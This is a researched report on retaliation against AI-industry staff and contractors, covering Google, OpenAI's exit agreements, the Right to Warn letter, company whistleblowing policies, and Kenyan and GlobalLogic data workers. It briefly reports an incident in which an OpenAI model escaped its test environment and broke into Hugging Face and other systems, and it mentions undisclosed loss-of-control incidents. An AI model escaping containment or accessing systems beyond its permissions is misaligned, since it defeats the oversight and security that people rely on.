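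Two of the organisers then said that Google was retaliating against them. According to the AI Now Institute, Whittaker wrote to colleagues that her role would be "changed dramatically" and that to stay she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics and at AI Now. Claire Stapleton said that Google had demoted her and reversed the decision only after she hired a lawyer. Google denied retaliating against either of them. If Stapleton's account is right, she needed a lawyer to undo the demotion, and not every employee can afford one. The two women held a company-wide meeting about retaliation and said that more than 300 people had sent in accounts of it. Because people chose whether to contribute, that number does not show how common retaliation was.

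Both women left Google in 2019. Whittaker says the company forced her out, while Google says she chose to leave, much as it later said of Gebru. Whittaker had expected to be forced out since the letter against Project Maven attracted wide attention. "You don't mess with the money like that and not get pushed out," she said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*.

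When an interviewer later referred to her "whistleblowing" at Google, Whittaker replied that she had done labour organising, according to the *Transcript* of the Futurist Summit. The distinction is legally important because federal labour law covers joint action over working conditions, and a protest about arbitration fits that description better than one about a military contract. AI Now's 2018 report had asked companies to protect conscientious objectors and whistleblowers and to tell staff what they were working on. The last request matters because engineers cannot object to a use of their work that they do not know about.

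### The criticism and Hinton's reply

Whittaker told Fast Company that she was disappointed by Hinton's "autumn-years redemption tour". She said he "didn't really show up" for Gebru, Mitchell and others who had risked their jobs when they were far less established than he was. She had not seen him at the rallies, or heard any support from him after Google hired what she called a union-busting firm. In her view, people can raise concerns effectively only if they are safe, so anyone who stays silent while a company punishes them is "tacitly endorsing" the punishment. She added that women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, had generally raised the earliest and most concrete concerns, but the public listened only once it was "hearing it from the father".

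Mitchell made a similar complaint to the Associated Press, in an article carried by Fortune (2023). She was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during a decade in a position of power, especially after Gebru's exit. She called it "a privilege" that he could skip over the discrimination, hateful language and non-consensual pornography already harming people and worry about "something farther off". Thalen's *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out* quotes Whittaker, who did not dispute that AI poses risks but wrote that women including Gebru, Mitchell and herself "rang the AI alarm years ago" and suffered retaliation for it.

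On CNN, Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, and that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker found the remark about Gebru stunning, because present harms fall hardest on people with the least power. She suggested that a man with millions of dollars and stakes in many AI start-ups could ignore those harms, and would feel threatened only by a machine that might displace men like him. She agreed that speaking out was easier after leaving if "personal ease is your metric", but thought employees had more power when they stayed and collectively refused to do the work.

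Hinton had invested in at least one start-up, Cohere, but that investment is a poor explanation for his warning, because the company's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called fears of extinction "detached from the reality" of what the models could do.

Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment. In 2025 he gave more attention to present harms. He said that people misusing AI accounted for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones, and that he talked mainly about AI taking control because many people doubted the risk was real. He also spoke at length about cyberattacks, election manipulation and job losses, though extinction remained his main subject.

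### Whether secure staff should speak first

Whittaker and Mitchell's criticism implies that people who can afford to lose their jobs should speak before those who cannot. Hinton could afford it better than most people. When Gebru lost her job, he was in his seventies, had sold a company and had spent seven years in a well-paid post. According to Lazarus, he had also left an earlier job in the United States on principle, over government funding of AI.

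It is hard to blame Hinton for not warning about a machine takeover in 2020, because he did not yet believe in one. He dates his change of mind to a "eureka month or two" around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when he was also struck that a Google model called PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He therefore delayed his public warning by months, not years. He has admitted that other people saw the danger 20 years earlier and that he was slow to understand it. That is a fair criticism of his judgement, but it does not show that he kept quiet to protect himself. His decision not to sign the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause was not necessarily timid either. He told CNN that he thought a pause would fail because developers in China would carry on.

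The complaint that Hinton did not support his colleagues is harder to answer. He could have disagreed with Gebru about language models and still thought that she should know who had objected to her paper. The Google employees who signed the petition against her dismissal, many of them presumably less secure than he was, called it "unprecedented research censorship", according to MIT Technology Review. A column from the IET, an engineering institution, suggested that Hinton thought senior employees should not take public positions that mix technical judgement with politics and morals. That is a reasonable worry about a speech on regulation, which listeners might take for company policy, but it is a weaker reason not to defend a colleague inside the company.

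Whittaker could describe only what she saw, and she did not know Hinton well. A vice president can object in private without organisers or reporters hearing of it. His support also might not have changed the outcome for Gebru, since neither the petition nor a director's resignation got her job back. The Walkout, which changed company policy within days, is better evidence that pressure from inside can work. But it needed thousands of people, and the two organisers who reported retaliation seem to have suffered more for it than most of those who joined them.

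### Cost, credibility and truth

Hinton's defenders can reply that his warning was valuable whenever it came, because people believed it. He had helped invent the technology, had no grievance against his employer, and was contradicting what he had thought for 49 of his 50 years in the field. Leaving Google probably also made his warning more credible, for the same reason he expected it to make his praise of the company more credible.

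Hinton's reputation gave him an audience but did not show that he was right, and he had no reliable way to estimate the danger. He told Lazarus in 2023 that someone who understands very little about two possible outcomes should give each a 50% chance. Two years later he often put the danger at 10 to 20%, and called the figure "just gut". Among his fellow prize-winners, Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, while LeCun, by Hinton's account, expected people to stay in control.

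What a speaker sacrifices by speaking out is a poor guide to whether the warning is accurate. Gebru's sacrifice is some evidence that she was sincere, but the case for her warnings about bias and propaganda rests on the published research she and her co-authors cited. One Twitter user quoted by Thalen wrote that Hinton was raising "the very same" concerns for which Google had silenced her team. The concerns did overlap on misinformation, since Hinton feared that people would no longer know what was true, but her team's paper did not warn, as he did, of machines seizing control.

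Part of Hinton's forecast has since come true. He told CNN that AI could program and would therefore find ways around the restrictions people put on it. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other platforms, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). The incident was far less serious than extinction, but it makes Whittaker's 2023 description of the threat as "largely kind of made up" look too dismissive. It doesn't weaken her point about present harms.

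People also no longer need to be famous for their warnings to be heard. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts that drew 169 million views, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. This was close to the support Whittaker had wanted from Hinton, but it came too late to protect Coxon's job.

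Hinton's credibility strengthens the complaint against him. If people believe him because of who he is, his support in 2020 would have helped Gebru more than the same support from a junior colleague. People who had taken greater risks could resent how easily he got attention, even if his later warning was worth hearing.

### Hinton's support for staff since 2023

In June 2024 Hinton endorsed the Right to Warn letter, in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to their confidentiality agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) quotes the letter's complaint that these agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". That August he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have protected employees and some contractors who reported serious AI dangers to the state. Both efforts would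 have helped people with far less money and fame than Hinton, but the governor vetoed the bill.

His more recent campaigning has focused on the companies' conduct. He told Lazarus in 2023 that he saw no chance of a pause, but *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he had joined calls to slow AI development. That month he also signed a letter from more than 100 experts who wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company. Another signatory, David Duvenaud, who once led a safety evaluation team at Anthropic, said that these evaluators, who would be outside auditors rather than company employees, "have to be protected from retaliation" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*).

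In October Hinton and more than 400 others called for an international body to oversee reporting of security incidents. Companies would report to it every incident in which a model escaped containment, and the reports would eventually be made public. Staff could then face less often the decision of whether to leak an incident their employer had kept quiet. Duvenaud said that OpenAI had not disclosed all of its loss-of-control incidents. An employee who reported an undisclosed incident would still need a law to stop the company from firing her.

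## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

The Right to Warn letter, which Hinton endorsed in June 2024, followed a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. On May 17, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. She wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

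### How the exit agreements worked

Companies often offer departing staff extra money to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI instead threatened to take away equity that staff had already earned. Documents that Vox published on May 22 show that OpenAI's separation letter told people with vested units, its form of equity, that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep those units. Those who signed the exit papers gave up legal claims against the company and accepted the lifelong ban on criticism.

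Most people signed. Some people had far less than 60 days to decide, and in two cases the papers expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a representative replied that the employee had to sign within seven days. OpenAI told a second employee, who wanted two more weeks, that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book".

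One man who refused to sign and consulted a lawyer received a different threat. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could sell their units only in tender offers, occasional sales that the company organised. New documents barred him from these sales unless he signed. He would still own units worth a great deal on paper, but he might never be able to sell them. OpenAI could make this threat and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

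The incorporation documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity let OpenAI decide who could sell and reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

A court might well have refused to enforce the agreement. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have argued that the incorporation documents had always made the equity conditional. Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR, signed the agreement when she left OpenAI. She wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online discussion of who had signed what, that according to more recent legal advice the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. A departing employee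 with no lawyer and a week to decide could not rely on a court refusing to enforce it.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo studied philosophy before joining OpenAI's governance team in 2022. He told the *New York Times* that in 2023 he urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. In a later statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, he said that he and his wife had thought hard and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he could not sign the exit agreement because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

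He was giving up the money to keep the option of criticising OpenAI later. He wrote online at the time that he was not sure what he would want to say and was a little scared of media attention. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

TIME put the equity at about $2 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value but guessed that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. On those figures, the family would have had at most about $350,000 without it. He said the family was doing fine.

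The clause threatened all of a person's vested equity. The table compares Kokotajlo with two invented colleagues: a founder with other investments and a recent hire whose first units have just vested.

| Person | Vested equity at stake | Total wealth | Share at stake | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder (invented) | $50 million | $200 million | 25% | $150 million |
| Kokotajlo (estimates) | $2 million | $2.35 million | 85% | $350,000 |
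| Recent hire (invented) | $250,000 | $270,000 | 93% | $20,000 |

The founder could lose 25 times as much money as Kokotajlo but would never need to work again. The recent hire could lose an eighth as much as Kokotajlo, would soon need another salary, and is the least able to pay a lawyer to find out whether the company could carry out its threat. Altman held no equity in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), so the clause could not have cost him anything. Forbes estimated his wealth at $3.1 billion, of which $2 million is less than 0.1%.

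Equity in a private company is also of little use in an emergency, because its owner cannot freely sell it. Fortune's *I'm just stuck* (2026) profiled a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of locked equity that he considered overvalued. Barnes had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before the dispute to avoid a conflict of interest with her work at METR, so she had none left to lose under the clause. People who joined early had more chances to sell, but those who left without selling faced tighter limits. CNBC, as quoted by Mowshowitz, found at least two tender offers in which former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity and current employees up to $10 million.

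### OpenAI's reversal

Altman apologised on May 18, the day after the first Vox report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the threat should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then found Kwon's signature on the separation letter and Altman's on the incorporation documents, which were dated April 10, 2023. The signatures make ignorance a weak excuse, though they don't prove that either executive read every clause. In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about OpenAI's practices and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025).

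OpenAI changed its terms within a week of the first report. In a memo on May 23, it told former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this freed a majority of past employees. Kokotajlo kept all the equity he had risked, which made up most of his family's wealth.

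Some former staff were still unsure where they stood. William Saunders, who had also left OpenAI, noted that the company had told some of them by email only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received a full release but noticed that he was still forbidden to mention that the agreement had existed. He asked OpenAI for permission before speaking publicly. OpenAI said that former employees had always been able to sell in tender offers at the same price as everyone else. It said it did not "expect that to change", but it did not promise never to exclude a critic.

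### Jan Leike's exit

Kokotajlo was one of several safety staff who left OpenAI that spring, as was Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, and OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote on Twitter that the company had neglected safety and given his team too few resources. Altman replied that there was a lot more to do.

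Leike's criticism revealed no secrets, so it was public dissent, but under the standard exit terms it could still have cost him his vested equity. He joined Anthropic the same month, which suggests his criticism did little harm to his career. A competitor had good reason to hire a well-known researcher with his experience, but someone two years out of university could not expect an offer that quickly.

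### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team, lost his job in spring 2024 after taking a concern to the board. He gave his account in a podcast interview that June, which Mowshowitz summarises. Aschenbrenner had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and methods from spies, especially Chinese ones, and he shared it with board members after a serious security incident. He said the human resources department gave him a formal warning for sharing it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

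Investigators later went through Aschenbrenner's communications and asked him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI then fired him for leaking. Six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document on AI safety with outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered confidential. He says that when he asked what the leak was, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, a timeline he regarded as public. OpenAI also said he had not been forthcoming during the investigation. Aschenbrenner says the company told him the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned.

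OpenAI disputes this. It told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. The newspaper was reporting on a hack from early 2023, which OpenAI said it had dealt with and told the board about before he joined. It is unclear whether he meant this incident.

Much of the dispute is about private conversations, so outsiders cannot settle it. Sharing an internal document outside the company can be a legitimate reason to dismiss someone, and Aschenbrenner admits he did so. But if OpenAI did tell him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him, it punished him for informing the people whose job was to oversee its executives. Even then, he might have had no claim under section 1102.5, because weak security is not necessarily illegal.

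His first equity, worth close to $1 million, was about to vest. OpenAI offered it to him if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Because he had not yet earned the equity, the offer was closer to an ordinary severance deal than Kokotajlo's case was. But refusing cost him more, because OpenAI later promised to honour vested units and he had none. He went on to found an investment fund.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

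In July 2024, news emerged that OpenAI insiders had complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, they said the NDAs were so broad that staff seemed to need the company's permission to raise concerns with regulators. The *Washington Post*, which obtained their letter, reported that they also accused OpenAI of making staff waive their right to SEC rewards for useful tips.

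The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC can enforce without showing that the company silenced any particular person. OpenAI replied that its policy had never barred staff from going to regulators. Transformer's December 2025 retrospective on the dispute mentions no penalty or settlement. The SEC does not usually announce investigations it closes without action, so it may have looked into the complaint and dropped it.

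The insiders had some success anyway. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, three months after the complaint became public. The Information reports that OpenAI has also dropped the exit terms that set off the dispute.

### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. Of the five who still worked at these companies, four were anonymous OpenAI staff. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name. He said he had nothing to warn about at his employer and signed because every company building such systems should earn public trust. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge.

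The signatories worried that AI could worsen inequality, spread misinformation and, at worst, escape human control and cause human extinction. They argued that the companies knew far more about these risks than anyone else, had little duty to tell governments and none to tell the public, and had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervised the companies properly, staff were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the companies themselves, and ordinary whistleblower law would not help because it focused on illegal acts, while many of the risks were "not yet regulated".

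Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave an example involving OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company would test its models for dangerous abilities. If managers under commercial pressure gave a team too little time to finish the tests, the company would have broken a promise to the public but, in 2024, probably no law. A member of the team could complain to the company, but if she told anyone else she might lose her job and be sued.

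The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those three recipients, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
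4. They would not retaliate against anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

Under the fourth principle, once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff would use it before going public and would release no more confidential information than necessary. Until then, they should remain free to go public. This gave companies a reason to build the process, since delay would leave their secrets less secure.

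### Objections about confidentiality and trust

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form but called the letter a serious error. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he argued that confidential information from a frontier AI company could be dangerous in itself, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgement. He thought it would have been enough to ask for freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

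He was also worried about trust inside the companies. Staff had always been free to talk publicly about the risk of catastrophe, he wrote, as long as they kept company secrets. If safety researchers reserved the right to break confidences, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The researchers would then learn about fewer dangers and be less able to prevent them.

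Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, citing her own experience. Colleagues invited her into discussions about product launches even though they knew she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example answers only part of Achiam's objection, since she was describing concerns raised inside the company. Colleagues who accept that she might stop a launch could still object to her giving the details to a newspaper.

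Achiam's account of how freely staff could speak is hard to reconcile with the exit agreements. OpenAI researchers could discuss the end of the world in general terms, but anyone who left and then criticised OpenAI itself risked losing their equity. He was right that the fourth principle was vague, because the letter did not define an adequate process or specify when one had failed. A researcher could decide that the process had failed even if a regulator had examined her concern carefully and disagreed.

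Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, replied that the aim was to get companies to create a procedure that people would use, and that companies would not bother unless failing to do so had consequences. Mowshowitz accepted the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He doubted that any company could credibly promise not to retaliate, and thought that someone facing a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who raise the alarm, even if they fire them.

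His view works for people who can bear the consequences. Someone with savings and a reputation who loses a job can find another, but a researcher on a sponsored visa may have to leave the country. If a system relies on personal sacrifice, the people who speak up will mostly be those who risk the least.

### What the companies adopted

The companies did the most to meet the first principle. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause before the letter appeared, and in July 2024 Anthropic publicly gave up such clauses in severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. No frontier AI company appears to have accepted the fourth principle.

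OpenAI's published policy partly meets the second. In the first version, from October 2024, the AI safety concerns that staff could raise were violations of laws, regulations or company policies (OpenAI (2024)). This left the same gap that the signatories complained of in whistleblower law, although a broken company promise such as Hilton's might have counted. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, is broader. Under it, staff can report anything that "could create a serious health or safety risk" to customers, society or the company. The researcher in San Francisco whose model helped with biological weapons could now report this under such a policy without finding a law that her employer had broken.

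Anthropic took longer to publish anything. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and more than 30 supporters began campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In its launch statement, *AI Companies*, AIWI asked the companies to disclose whom the policies protected, what staff could report, how the company investigated reports, and which outside bodies staff could approach. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

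That December, Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed this as a partial step. The published document does not cover concerns unrelated to those rules. OpenAI revised its own policy a few weeks later, and The Information judged that OpenAI had outdone Anthropic.

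The other three companies in the table had not published a policy by late 2025. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had one but kept it private. Meta and Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Yes, since 2024; revised 2026 | In part, since December 2025 | Not by late 2025 | Not by late 2025 | Not by late 2025 |
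| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes, by hotline, for breaches of its scaling policy | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public |
| Outside recipients | Recognises staff's right to make protected disclosures | Told the Future of Life Institute that it protects external reports | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public |
| Former staff | 2024 version defined its scope as officers, employees and "extended workers" | Published policy is for people working for the company | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public |
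| Non-disparagement | Removed from standard exit papers, 2024 | Given up in severance agreements, 2024 | No known commitment | No known commitment | No known commitment |

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical book about the company in 2025. Meta enforced an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. At a public event in London that autumn, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came close to Facebook. Her case did not concern AI, but it gives some idea of Meta's attitude to dissent, and Meta has published no policy assuring its AI researchers that it would treat them differently.

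The most obvious gap in the published policies concerns former staff. The signatories had asked for a process open to former staff, and eight of the 13 had themselves left AI companies. People who have left can no longer be fired, so they are often the first to speak, but they may still hold equity they can't sell without the company's permission.

### How far staff can rely on these policies

Publishing the rules lets employees read them in advance, but it does not show whether the rules work. AIWI also asks companies to publish the number of reports they receive and the outcomes. The comparison on its campaign page found that none of the six companies examined did so. Transformer points to another weakness in OpenAI's system, which sends reports through the legal department. The same lawyers would defend the company if an employee who made a report later sued.

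AIWI also warns that people who report internally may be taking a greater risk than they realise. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues on companies that broke federal whistleblower laws by retaliating, which found that more than nine in ten cases involved someone who had reported internally. This shows that using a company's own channel does not protect people from retaliation, but not that going to a regulator is safer. Most people tell a manager first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if both routes were equally dangerous.

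A promise in a company policy also does not by itself give employees a legal right. AIWI explains that such policies usually bind the employer only if they say so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them, and most US technology companies' contracts preserve at-will employment. OpenAI's 2026 policy states that the company does not tolerate retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, but an employee fired for doing so would still need a statute or an enforceable contract to get the job back. OpenAI could also bring back the exit agreements, since it gave them up voluntarily, although a bill before Congress would make contracts that waive whistleblower rights unenforceable.

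## Contract workers who label data and moderate content

Unlike the OpenAI staff who objected to the company's exit agreements, many of the people who help train AI models have no equity to lose, and they work for a different company from the one that owns the model. Some label images and text for models to learn from. Others grade a chatbot's answers and rewrite the bad ones, or sort through violent and sexual material so that a model learns to filter it out. Content moderators do similar work for social networks, deciding which posts to take down. Kenyan workers do much of this work for low pay, and *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that they also do the work behind sex chatbots.

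People in these jobs can see a model fail before the public does. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, helps train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. Another rater of Google's AI, quoted by Business Standard, compared the job to a lifeguard's on a beach.

Sawyer's employment also shows how long the chain of companies can be. Google hires GlobalLogic, an engineering firm owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and hires others, including Sawyer, through staffing agencies. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) found that agency workers earned about two-thirds of what their colleagues did because the agencies took a cut. Shannon Wait, a union organiser, estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors.

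### Daniel Motaung and the Sama moderators

In 2019 Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, recruited Daniel Motaung from South Africa to moderate Facebook posts in Nairobi. He had finished university and needed to support his family. According to legal filings cited in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's case profile *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, Sama's advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing content. In DW's *Kenya*, Motaung says he earned as little as $2.20 an hour to view posts that included beheadings and child abuse. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression, and his epilepsy returned.

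Motaung tried to form a trade union, which is a right under Kenya's constitution, and Sama fired him soon afterwards. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. It also accused him of putting its relationship with Meta, Facebook's parent company, at "great risk". The second accusation suggests that Sama was worried about losing its client, though it doesn't disprove the first.

In May 2022 he sued both companies in Nairobi, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. He asked for compensation, and for outsourced moderators to get the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees. Sama called the allegations inaccurate. Meta replied that it "was not and has never been his employer". A month later, lawyers for the two companies asked the court to stop him from talking to the press, arguing that he might prejudice the case. About 80 non-profit organisations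 backed him, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*.

In January 2023, Sama's moderation work for Meta in Nairobi ended. More than 200 people lost their jobs, and many also lost their work permits. In March, 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. They alleged that the redundancies were retaliation for a petition about working conditions, and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. Meta said it had never employed the moderators.

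The moderators won several early rulings. In June 2023 a judge called Meta the "true employer" of the 260 moderators at the Nairobi hub and blocked the dismissals, as NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators* reported. The court also ordered psychiatric care for them. Mediation failed that autumn, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no power over it, which allowed both lawsuits to continue.

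Neither case had reached trial by February 12, 2026, when the employment court was due to rule in both. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reported that the judge postponed the rulings without setting a new date. By then, Motaung had been waiting for almost four years. In August 2026, another 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

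Kenya's government sided with the companies. Two months after the appeal ruling, it proposed a bill that would make outsourcing companies responsible for any claim their employees brought. *Kenya*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies corporations, concludes that workers could then sue Sama but not Meta. President William Ruto told a public meeting that December that "we have changed the law" and that nobody would take Sama to court again. Meta denied lobbying for the bill. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lead lawyer, is challenging it as unconstitutional because the workers it affects had no say in it.

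### The smart-glasses disclosures and Sama's liquidation

Sama workers in Nairobi also labelled video to train Meta's AI. In February 2026 some of them told two Swedish newspapers that they had watched footage from Meta's smart glasses of people using the toilet or having sex. This was whistleblowing in a stricter sense than Motaung's union campaign, because the workers disclosed a harm to other people. Because they went to newspapers, it was also a third-party disclosure, which the law protects least.

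Less than two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) dates the redundancy notice to April 16. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reports that the workers got six days' notice and that British and Kenyan regulators opened investigations into the footage. In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Meta said Sama had not met its standards, which Sama disputed. A Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that Meta was punishing staff for speaking out, and Meta did not address this.

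The timing is suggestive, but Meta might also have ended the contract because it objected to how Sama handled private footage. Either way, most of the 1,108 people who lost their jobs had probably not talked to a newspaper. When a client can drop a whole workforce over what a few people disclosed, workers have reason to discourage one another from speaking.

In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was closing down and selling its assets. Sama blamed lawsuits, though losing a contract that supported much of its Nairobi business must also have hurt. The liquidation makes it more urgent to settle who employed the moderators, because if only Sama is liable, workers who win in court may have to compete with its other creditors for whatever money is left. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content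 Moderators' Mental Health* that later that month Mutemi's organisation, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

### The GlobalLogic raters

Ricardo Levario spent almost a decade working in elementary schools before joining GlobalLogic in May 2023. He was one of its first 25 "super raters", who usually have advanced degrees. GlobalLogic classified him as temporary for a year, without paid time off. Fraizer reports that generalist raters started at $16 an hour and super raters at $20 or more. *WIRED* later found that super raters earned $28 to $32 if GlobalLogic employed them directly and $18 to $22 if they came from agencies, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

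On January 21, 2025, Levario and other members of the Alphabet Workers Union used the company's social channels to send a survey about pay and conditions to all 1,800 raters. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. At a staff meeting, a manager encouraged people to keep chatting about films and pets but said that talk about money and benefits was not "work-appropriate to share with everyone".

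The next day, Levario filed a whistleblower complaint about GlobalLogic's management with its parent company, Hitachi. The reply came from GlobalLogic's own head of human resources at 8:59 a.m. the following Monday, and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job. He says the company told him he had violated the new policy on social channels.

Michael Bailey, another super rater, told colleagues it would be nice to have their laid-off co-workers back to help with a growing workload. Managers called him to a disciplinary meeting about his efforts to "rally the troops". He recorded the meeting with their consent and shared the audio in a private chat for union members. A manager got into the chat and saw the recording, and GlobalLogic fired him too. It then fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that they might lose the right to join the union if they took on management duties.

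GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google responded in a statement that "these individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). It added that it audits suppliers' compliance with its code of conduct.

The union took the dispute to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces federal labour law. NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) records a February 18, 2025, charge alleging retaliation and unlawful workplace rules. NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer/GlobalLogic and Hitachi as Joint Employer* (2025) records a March charge that adds an allegation of coercive actions such as surveillance and names a staffing agency. The union filed a third charge on May 30, alleging an unlawful discharge, and the NLRB still listed it as open in April 2026.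 None of the three dockets shows a hearing or a decision. An individual in Florida filed another charge against GlobalLogic in December 2025, but NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025) does not show whether that person rated Google's AI.

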